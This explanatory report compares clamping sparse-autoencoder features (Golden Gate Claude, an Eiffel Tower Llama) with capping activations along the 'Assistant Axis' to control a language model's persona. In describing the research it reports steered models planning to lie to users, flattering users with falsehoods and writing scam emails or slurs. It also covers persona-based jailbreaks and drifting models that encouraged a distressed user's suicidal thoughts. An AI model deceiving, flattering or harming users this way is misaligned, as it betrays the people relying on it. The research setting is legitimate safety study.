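# Clamping sparse-autoencoder features versus clamping residual-stream directions to control a language model's persona

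## What does it mean to clamp something inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. To compute the probabilities, the network first computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone running the model on their own hardware can read and overwrite. Clamping something inside a language model means adding code that overwrites activations to hold one chosen quantity at a set value, or to stop it from passing a set limit, while the model otherwise runs as usual. Clamping doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

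This report compares two kinds of clamping. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the San Francisco bridge, by holding one "feature" of an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder far above its normal value. Activation capping along the "Assistant Axis" uses no auxiliary network. It limits how far the model's internal state points in one direction, to keep the model in its trained character.

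### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as fragments called tokens. Most modern language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and pass it through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately.

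Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h_after = h_before + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

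Interventions on the residual stream work because the stream is additive. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit made halfway through the model is available to every later layer. Attention then carries the edit to later tokens, but not to earlier ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that settle its meaning come afterwards.

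### Directions and projections

There is little reason to expect each number in the residual stream to have a meaning of its own, with the 512th, say, standing for politeness. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the layers' matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Because the individual coordinates are not special, researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

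A direction is a vector of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, which measures how far the activation points that way. For example, if a two-dimensional activation is (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting those three units along the direction leaves (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which is at a right angle to the direction.

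Suppose someone wants the projection to be 6. Adding three more units of the direction moves the arrow's tip to (6.8, 2.4), and the part at a right angle is still (3.2, −2.4). This is the attraction of working with directions: one reading changes and everything perpendicular to it stays put. (There is a small catch. Each layer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it, so a very large push along one direction shrinks everything else by comparison.)

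The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version, that directions best describe every concept, from a weaker one, that they best describe only some. The survey finds good support for the weaker version, and enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

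Refusal is probably the best-known success. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes how, in several openly released chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will decline a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. The second finding doesn't follow from the first, because a direction that predicts a behavior may not control it. Even a direction that does control refusal may not be the only one, and Barez and colleagues caution that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, with the known direction capturing only some of it.

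### Why concepts crowd into the same space

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more than n concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by giving concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between the concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present together, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap is tolerable because two concepts are rarely present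 at once.

Levine calculates the interference in the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the projection onto the first is 1.31, because the second concept adds 0.31. Clamping has a similar side effect, since pushing an activation one unit along the first direction also raises its projection onto each neighbour by 0.31. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But an intervention that is large or applied at every token increases the effect of even small overlaps.

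Despite the popularity of superposition, how far it describes real language models is unsettled, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons inside MLPs describe the model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens one argument for needing the autoencoders. But the residual stream has no neurons in this sense, so anyone intervening there still has to find a direction.

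### Two ways of finding a direction

The simpler way to find a direction starts with two sets of labelled texts, one with the concept present and one with it absent. Researchers run the model on both sets and subtract the average activation on the second from the average on the first. The result is called a contrast vector, or difference-in-means, and scaling it to length one gives a direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method, Activation Addition, that used a single pair of prompts, and its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs.

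A contrast vector captures every difference between the two sets of examples, intended or not. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the common unintended differences. If the polite examples are also longer, the "politeness" direction will be partly a length direction, and pushing along it may well make the answers longer too.

The other way needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, drawn from a large dictionary that it learns as it goes. Call the activation x. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each dictionary entry i:

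f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

Here w_i and c_i are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each entry a direction d_i and adds them up, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

A feature is a dictionary entry with a non-negative activation f_i and a decoder direction d_i. (Many authors use the word more loosely, for any concept a model represents.) The encoder detects the feature along a vector w_i, and the decoder writes it along a different vector, d_i.

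Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature activations, so that most of them are zero for any given token. The two goals conflict, and the reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

In the sheet-of-paper example, the activation is at (5, 0). Suppose b is zero and two features are active, one with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 3, the other with direction (0.8, −0.6) and activation 3.5. Their sum is (4.6, 0.3), so the error is (0.4, −0.3). An activation of 4 on the second feature would have made the match exact. Activations typically fall short like this because the penalty is lower for smaller activations, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

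The reconstruction error can be large in real SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

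Anyone who edits a feature therefore has to decide whether to keep the error e. If they drop it, the SAE's output replaces the activation in the residual stream. In the toy example, this moves the activation from (5, 0) to (4.6, 0.3) before they edit any feature. If they keep it, the code computes e first, edits the feature, runs the decoder and adds e back, so an SAE with no edited features leaves the activation unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen keep the error and say they take the procedure from Templeton and colleagues.

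An SAE still requires labelling, but the work comes after training, when someone has to find which of several million unlabelled features relates to, say, flattery. In return, Templeton and colleagues argue, a single training run produces the whole dictionary of features, which may include concepts that nobody would have thought to collect texts for.

### The rules for intervening

There are several ways to control a quantity such as a feature's activation or a projection. Additive steering adds the same multiple of the direction at every token, regardless of the quantity's current value. A fixed clamp sets the quantity to the same value at every token. A floor changes only values below a threshold, raising them to the threshold. A ceiling changes only values above a threshold, lowering them to the threshold. The table shows what each method does to a token where the quantity starts at 3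 and one where it starts at 8.

| Rule | Starts at 3 | Starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering, +3 | 6 | 11 |
| Fixed clamp at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Floor at 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Ceiling at 6 | 3 | 6 |

Three of the four rules have exactly the same effect on the token that starts at 3, but they differ on other tokens. Additive steering pushes the second token even higher, although it was already high. The fixed clamp sets both tokens to the same value, which erases whatever the model was encoding in the difference between them. A floor or a ceiling changes only tokens that are out of bounds.

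The published terms are a little confusing. Templeton and colleagues use "clamp" to mean holding a feature at a fixed value, sometimes several times higher than the feature ever reaches on its own, and sometimes negative, which the encoder could never produce. The form of activation capping used in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor, although the name suggests a ceiling.

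### Persona traits and persona drift

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue the words of almost any character. Later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful AI assistant. A persona is the character a model is playing at the moment, and a persona trait, such as diplomacy, is a lasting disposition of that character that shows whatever the subject. Lu and colleagues asked their models "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" because a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer differently.

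Both features and directions can relate to a model's persona. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on dialogue and on the idea of assistants. When they clamped it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model no longer said it was an AI made by Anthropic and instead described itself as a person who was there to help. The Assistant Axis is a contrast vector, calculated as a model's average activation in its default character minus its average activation over the many other roles that Lu and colleagues had it play.

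Persona drift happens when a model moves away from its trained default character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues tracked it by projecting the activations in each reply onto the Assistant Axis. The models stayed near their default in simulated conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its projection fell during the conversation, and it ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts, though no one had tried to trick it into doing so.

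Traits are awkward to control because they affect almost every sentence a chatbot writes, whereas a topic such as a bridge is easy to spot. An intervention on a trait therefore usually has to run all the time, including while the model is doing arithmetic or following formatting instructions. An intervention that reduces flattery might also make the model cold, or cause it to refuse reasonable requests or make arithmetic errors. These unintended changes are called off-target effects.

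We therefore have two questions to ask of the evidence. Which changes a persona trait with fewer off-target effects, clamping an SAE feature or clamping a residual-stream direction? When clamping a feature does cause damage, does the damage come from the reconstruction error, or would it occur even with a perfect reconstruction?

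## How did Golden Gate Claude clamp a feature?

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. It remains the best-known example of clamping a feature, though Claude 3 Sonnet has long been superseded and is no longer a guide to how Claude behaves. Templeton and colleagues describe the method in an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and they used it on features for flattery and secrecy as well as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

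### The procedure

The clamp acts at the model's middle layer. For each token, the code sets one feature's activation to the chosen value and leaves the other features unchanged. It then adds the autoencoder's original reconstruction error to the new reconstruction before the later layers run.

In the earlier toy example, the activation is (5, 0), the two features have activations of 3 and 3.5, and the error is (0.4, −0.3). Clamping the first feature to 10 gives a new reconstruction of 10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (8.8, 5.9). Adding the error back gives (9.2, 5.6), which the later layers receive.

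Templeton and colleagues apply this clamp at every token position in every input, so the feature has the same value on the word "Bridge" as on a comma in a question about tax.

Features differ in how strongly they normally activate, so Templeton and colleagues state their settings as multiples of a feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training text. They typically tried settings between −10× and 10×, and the strength needed varied from feature to feature. At around ±100×, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

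Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond their natural range to get interesting results. This is a bit odd. If the feature reaches 1× when the model reads a sentence about the bridge, one might expect 1× to be enough to make it write about the bridge. The researchers suspect they needed higher settings because they changed only one feature, when several related features would normally be active together.

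In one example from Templeton and colleagues, the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" is the one for the bridge itself. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The clamp raises the first feature and leaves the other four unchanged, probably at or near zero in most conversations. The first feature may then need a much larger value to have the effect that all five would normally have together. The researchers offer this explanation as a guess and didn't test it.

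### A day with the bridge

Clamping the bridge feature at 10× changed what the model said about itself. When asked about its physical form, Claude would normally answer that it is an AI model and has none. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the clamped model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body.

Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to a clamped model on its website for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), gives some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither added a hidden instruction to the conversation nor retrained the model. Anthropic didn't say how strong the clamp was,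 so the public version may not have used the 10× setting.

Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge even when answering unrelated requests. In *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog before pouring the chocolate over the bridge.

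*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) contains the full text of a longer conversation that is more informative about persona. When asked who it was, the model said it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, with no physical form and a particular fascination with the Golden Gate Bridge. It then denied being obsessed with the bridge or having kept mentioning it. The user proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies. The model agreed cheerfully and lost several times. At one point it refused to say where it was because that would involve "the iconic bridge", and offered bright orange and churning fog as hints.

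In this conversation the model kept its name and its eager, apologetic manner, but it couldn't follow a simple instruction or accurately describe its previous replies. The laboratory model had lost its identity as an AI. The two models may have been clamped at different strengths, and one conversation is weak evidence, but the effect of a topic clamp on how a model describes itself can evidently vary widely.

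*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) collected users' reactions, most of them delighted. One user, however, objected that the clamp "breaks the model too much", because the model was misreading questions as well as changing the subject, and wished for a slider to turn it down. Anthropic had warned that the model might behave in jarring ways. The damage is a poor guide to what a gentler clamp would do, because Anthropic presumably chose a strength that made the effect obvious.

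### Clamping features for character traits

A bridge is not a personality trait, but several of the other features that Templeton and colleagues clamped come close to being one.

| Feature | Setting | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in a scratchpad for thinking aloud, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
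| Internal conflict | 2× | Admitted that it couldn't forget a word the user had told it to forget |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for the abuse |

The flattery example is the clearest. Without the clamp, the model politely told the user that people had used the saying since at least the 1800s. With the clamp, it falsely agreed that the saying was new and called the user "an unmatched genius". It is debatable whether the falsehood counts as an off-target effect, since agreeing with untrue claims is a large part of what people mean by sycophancy. A fairer test would be to ask the clamped model for facts that have no bearing on anyone's pride, but Templeton and colleagues don't report doing so.

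The link between a feature and a trait can be indirect, as the example about forgetting shows. When asked to forget a word, the unclamped model said that it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its context. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising it made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also made the model answer truthfully, and someone looking for an honesty control would probably have tried that feature without considering the one for conflicts.

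Clamping the feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its natural maximum got the model to write abuse that its training normally prevents. But the model also called itself a "deplorable bot" that ought to be removed from the internet, so its trained character was still affecting the text. Templeton and colleagues found the exchange unnerving.

These are all single demonstrations, which show that a feature can change a trait but not how often this works or what else changes. Stephen Casper, a researcher whose criticisms Mowshowitz quotes at length, had predicted before publication that the paper would contain hand-picked examples of this kind and no proof that SAEs beat existing tools. He thought the results confirmed this. Mowshowitz considers this too harsh, because Anthropic was asking whether the technique works at all on a large model. That seems a reasonable defence of the paper,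 but it leaves open how well the technique works in practice.

Templeton and colleagues informally compared clamping with contrast vectors on seven concepts for which clamping a feature had worked. They built each contrast vector from the example texts, usually one or two, that had led them to the feature. They then added multiples of the vector to the model's activations, adjusting the strength by hand until the output changed but still made sense. The contrast vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature gave useful results.

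This comparison favours features in two ways. All seven concepts were ones where a feature had already succeeded, which excluded any concept where only the contrast vector worked. With only one or two examples, a contrast vector is also especially likely to pick up accidental differences between the texts. Templeton and colleagues say that contrast vectors might do as well or better with more data. They did show that a ready-made dictionary helps when someone has very few examples.

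### Is it really a Golden Gate Bridge feature?

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. To check the names, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations for each of several features and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text matched the feature's name, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included some on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

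However, weak activations are far more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, points out that text at the feature's median activation is scored as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid" and estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

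Templeton and colleagues partly anticipated this critique. They doubt that very weak activations mean much, and they note that the largest activations influence behaviour most. One reader of the critique suggested weighting each activation by its size, which would make the feature's name look more accurate.

The objection about weak activations matters little for a clamp at 10×, and the critic accepts that a strong clamp on the bridge feature does what the name suggests. The objection matters more for gentler uses. Suppose someone wants a less flattering model and holds the sycophantic praise feature at zero. This removes the rare strong activations, which are about flattery, and also the many weak ones, which may be doing something else. The critic made the same point about a feature for errors in computer code, arguing that removing its weak activations will make the model less capable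 if later layers use them for other work.

The same reader also noted contrary evidence from Templeton and colleagues, who clamped the code-error feature to −5× and showed the model a program with a bug. The model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug, so suppressing the feature had the effect its name suggests. But this test used buggy code, so it doesn't show how the clamp would affect the model on other tasks.

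A given SAE is also not guaranteed to contain a feature for the trait someone wants to clamp. The critique took 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues list from their smallest SAE, looked for counterparts among those listed from the largest, and found seven. The lists were not meant to be complete, however, and another reader estimated an 80% chance that a proper search would find at least some of the missing ones.

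### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Anthropic's model and SAEs are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of Hugging Face tried the nearest equivalent, which was to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, into a chatbot obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. Louapre used SAEs that other researchers had published.

At layer 15 of the model's 32, Louapre found one feature that was clearly about the tower, number 21576, with a natural maximum of 4.77. In early trials, Louapre steered additively along the feature's decoder direction, and the right strength depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed little effect at 8 beyond a hint of French food, and clearly brought in the tower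 at 11. Above 20, nearly everything was gibberish. Louapre had expected to need a strength between 25 and 50, based on Anthropic's settings of five to ten times the maximum.

To find the best strength, Louapre had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether they mentioned the Eiffel Tower, whether they followed the instruction, and whether they were fluent. The grading scheme comes from AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods. At low strengths, the answers looked normal. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, they began to mention the tower, and the grades for following the instruction and fluency fell sharply. At still higher strengths, the answers stopped mentioning the tower, and the model wrote strings of the letter E.

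The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activations, or about twice the feature's natural maximum. Louapre tested it on 400 new prompts and compared it with an unmodified model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

| Grade (0 to 2) | Additive steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower included | 1.03 | Higher |
| Instruction followed | 1.35 | Higher |
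| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The harmonic mean of an answer's three grades is zero if any grade is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one grade, which the three separate averages obscure. Repetition was much of the problem. The simple instruction did better on every measure.

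Those figures are for additive steering. When Louapre switched to a fixed clamp at the same strength, the tower appeared more often and the other grades didn't fall. This may be because addition can push a feature too high when the preceding text has already raised it. The model may also have features that suppress the tower when it comes up too much, which a clamp would help override. Louapre didn't test either explanation. AxBench had instead found that addition worked better than clamping on Google's Gemma models. Choosing tokens less randomly and penalising repeated ones also improved fluency, though these changes affect how the program picks words rather than the feature.

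Louapre doesn't know why Claude 3 Sonnet could take ten times the feature's maximum when Llama broke down at about four. Part of the reason may be that these settings are multiples of each feature's maximum, which can be larger or smaller relative to the model's activation. In Llama, the feature's maximum is about a quarter of the activation's length, so a 10× setting would add a vector two and a half times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude were a twentieth of the activation's length, 10× would come to half the length, the same relative strength that worked best in Llama. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to check this. Still, "10×" in one model can't be compared directly with "2×" in another, and a setting copied from one feature to another may have an unexpected effect.

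Louapre also tried clamping several features together, which is relevant to the guess that one feature needs an unnaturally high value because the features that usually activate with it are inactive. A search across the available layers found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower. Louapre kept the eight in layers 11 to 23 and used an automatic search to set their strengths. Clamping eight features worked only marginally better than clamping one. Fluency and instruction-following improved a little, but the tower appeared slightly less often. The search may have missed the best settings because the grades were very noisy, or the features may have duplicated one another. The result is weak evidence against the guess, because Templeton and colleagues had in mind related features at the same layer, and Louapre's eight were spread over four layers.

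## How does capping a residual-stream direction hold a persona in place?

Activation capping keeps the activation's projection onto one residual-stream direction within its usual range. In contrast, Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by pushing one feature far above any value it reaches on its own. Lu and colleagues introduced capping in January 2026. They used open models and published their code, so other researchers have been able to repeat parts of the work and find some of its weak points.

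### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). The researchers asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 responses per role. They did this with Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

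Models don't always take on the role they are given. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. The researchers therefore used another language model to classify each response as fully in character, partly in character or out of character, and dropped the out-of-character responses. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a role vector, keeping full and partial performances separate. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

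To see how the characters differ, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the models' default character was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, it was somewhere in the middle. The characters these models can play therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the assistant.

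The Assistant Axis, the contrast vector between the default character and the other roles, is simpler to calculate than the first component and gives a similar direction. Lu and colleagues computed one at every layer, using only the fully in-character role vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They recommend the contrast vector because the first component isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the first component didn't clearly separate the assistant from the other roles.

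### What the axis controls

Before capping anything, Lu and colleagues checked that the axis affects behaviour by steering additively along it. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be a debugger, it stopped giving its own name and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further in that direction often made the models write mystical, theatrical prose.

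Steering models towards the assistant end of the direction made persona-based jailbreaks less effective. These prompts try to get a model past its safety training by assigning it a character who would comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The steered models usually still answered the question, but with something harmless, such as organising a boycott.

A low projection only moderately predicts harmful behaviour. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. A floor on this axis therefore keeps the model out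 of a region that contains many harmless characters as well as some dangerous ones.

The axis also reflects many traits rather than one. Lu and colleagues compared 240 traits with it in Qwen. Those at the assistant end included "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and those at the other end included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". Someone who wants to reduce only flattery would need a narrower direction, such as a persona vector, which is a contrast vector for one trait.

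### The capping rule

Activation capping changes the activation h at a given layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the difference is negative, and subtracting it adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

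In the earlier toy example, where the projection is 3, a threshold of 6 makes the minimum −3, so the rule adds three units of the direction. A threshold of 2 leaves the activation unchanged. Replacing min with max makes the threshold an upper limit on the projection instead of a lower limit.

The rule works only if v has length one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states explicitly. This is easy to get wrong because subtracting one average from another gives a vector of some other length. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the axis in Qwen's middle layer at about 23 units long. Using that vector unscaled would make every correction more than 500 times too large, because the vector's length enters the calculation twice.

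Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, explains that constantly steering towards the assistant can also reduce jailbreaks but risks making the model less capable. The researchers instead used a floor, which is meant to leave the model alone whenever it is already in character.

### Choosing the threshold and the layers

To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 responses, some in the default character and some in others. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harm and preserving ability.

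They also report that the default assistant's average projection is at about the 25th percentile, which is surprisingly low for a character that is supposed to be at the high end of the axis. One possible reason is that the pool included responses from a parallel experiment on traits, many of which may have been close to the assistant in character. A floor at the assistant's own average is stricter than "normal range" suggests. The projections of individual tokens vary around that average, so the cap presumably raises many of them in ordinary replies, if only slightly.

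Lu and colleagues then searched for the best layers to cap by trying blocks of different widths at different depths. They settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The cap applies at every token, and each layer has its own version of the axis.

Capping had no useful effect unless it covered several layers. The researchers don't explain why, but later layers may lower the projection again as they add to the residual stream. Capping a block of layers corrects the projection at each one. Additive steering did work from a single middle layer, perhaps because it can push the projection well past its normal value, whereas capping only raises it to a set minimum.

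### Fewer harmful answers at little measured cost

Lu and colleagues tested the capped Qwen and Llama on 1,100 combinations of a persona-based jailbreak and a harmful question. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%. Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly.

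A 60% reduction still leaves a lot of harmful answers. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35% of the attacks working. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the harmful questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

The researchers also chose the layers and the percentile by their results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the published scores are the best of many attempts and were not confirmed on new questions. Luck is unlikely to account for most of a 60% drop on 1,100 prompts. The finding that capping does not lower benchmark scores is less certain, because it depends on small differences. EQ-Bench has only 171 questions, and the researchers ranked settings by adding up the changes on all four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. In a related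 experiment, running the model with different software was enough to lower scores by 2% to 3%.

When Lu and colleagues capped the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis, they prevented fewer harmful responses in both models, even though the two directions are similar.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

The researchers also reran conversations in which a model had behaved badly, using the same user messages but with the cap on.

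In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Without the cap, Qwen was cautious at first, but its projection onto the direction fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". With the cap, Qwen stayed measured about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

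In the conversation where Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model was still sympathetic, but it suggested talking to other people and recognised the later messages as signs of serious distress. In a similar conversation, an uncapped Qwen promised to be an isolated user's constant companion, while the capped version encouraged contact with others. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped answers are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

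Replaying the messages makes the comparison easy to follow but slightly artificial, because the user's later messages were replies to the uncapped model. A real person who received calmer answers would probably have written something else. The researchers say the mismatch didn't seriously disrupt the conversations. They also used these conversations to confirm their choice of setting, so they are not an independent test.

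A fourth conversation shows that a model can recover without a cap. A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped at once. The projection rose again when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. By the time the user asked about fake passports, Qwen refused in half of the runs. This fits the simulated conversations, where the latest user message was a good predictor of the projection in the next reply. Drift in these models seems to be largely a reaction to what the user has just said, rather than something that builds up by itself.

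### What might a cap take away?

Holding a model close to its assistant character may make it worse at playing other characters. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that most lowered the projection, along with emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life. A user who asks for a rougher, more ironic short story is therefore likely to trigger the cap, even though the request is harmless.

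None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. The only direct evidence is the broker conversation, where the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is encouraging, but it is one conversation, and a broker is much closer to the assistant than a ghost or a bard. I expect capping to make the model worse at playing those stranger characters.

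Capping's effect on warmth is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills", and the scores held up. But EQ-Bench doesn't measure whether a distressed person finds the replies kind. The effect may also vary between models, because the cap preserves whatever character a model has by default. The traits closest to Llama's default include "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive", while Gemma's default is closer to "calm" and "methodical".

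Lu and colleagues list several other limits. Their models were all dense, meaning that every weight is used for every token, and none was a frontier model at the time. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and they switched off its thinking mode. Language models played the users in the long conversations. The researchers also doubt that a single linear direction can represent the whole assistant persona, since some of it may be nonlinear or stored in the weights without appearing in the activations.

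### Where the calibration fails

The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo and colleagues recalculated it for Qwen with only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

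The threshold transfers even less well. In all 30 languages, Qwen's average activation in its default character was below the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. The cap would therefore act on ordinary replies, most strongly in the languages with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues measured the projections but didn't run the cap, so their work doesn't show whether this would damage the replies or make them safer. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

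Further training may also leave the cap miscalibrated. The project page *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, on the research-funding site Manifund, describes applying the published Qwen settings to versions of the model that further training had made misaligned. Even the most aggressive setting didn't reliably remove the bad behaviour. The researchers are not confident that this counts against capping, because the axis and thresholds came from the original model and may not suit the retrained ones.

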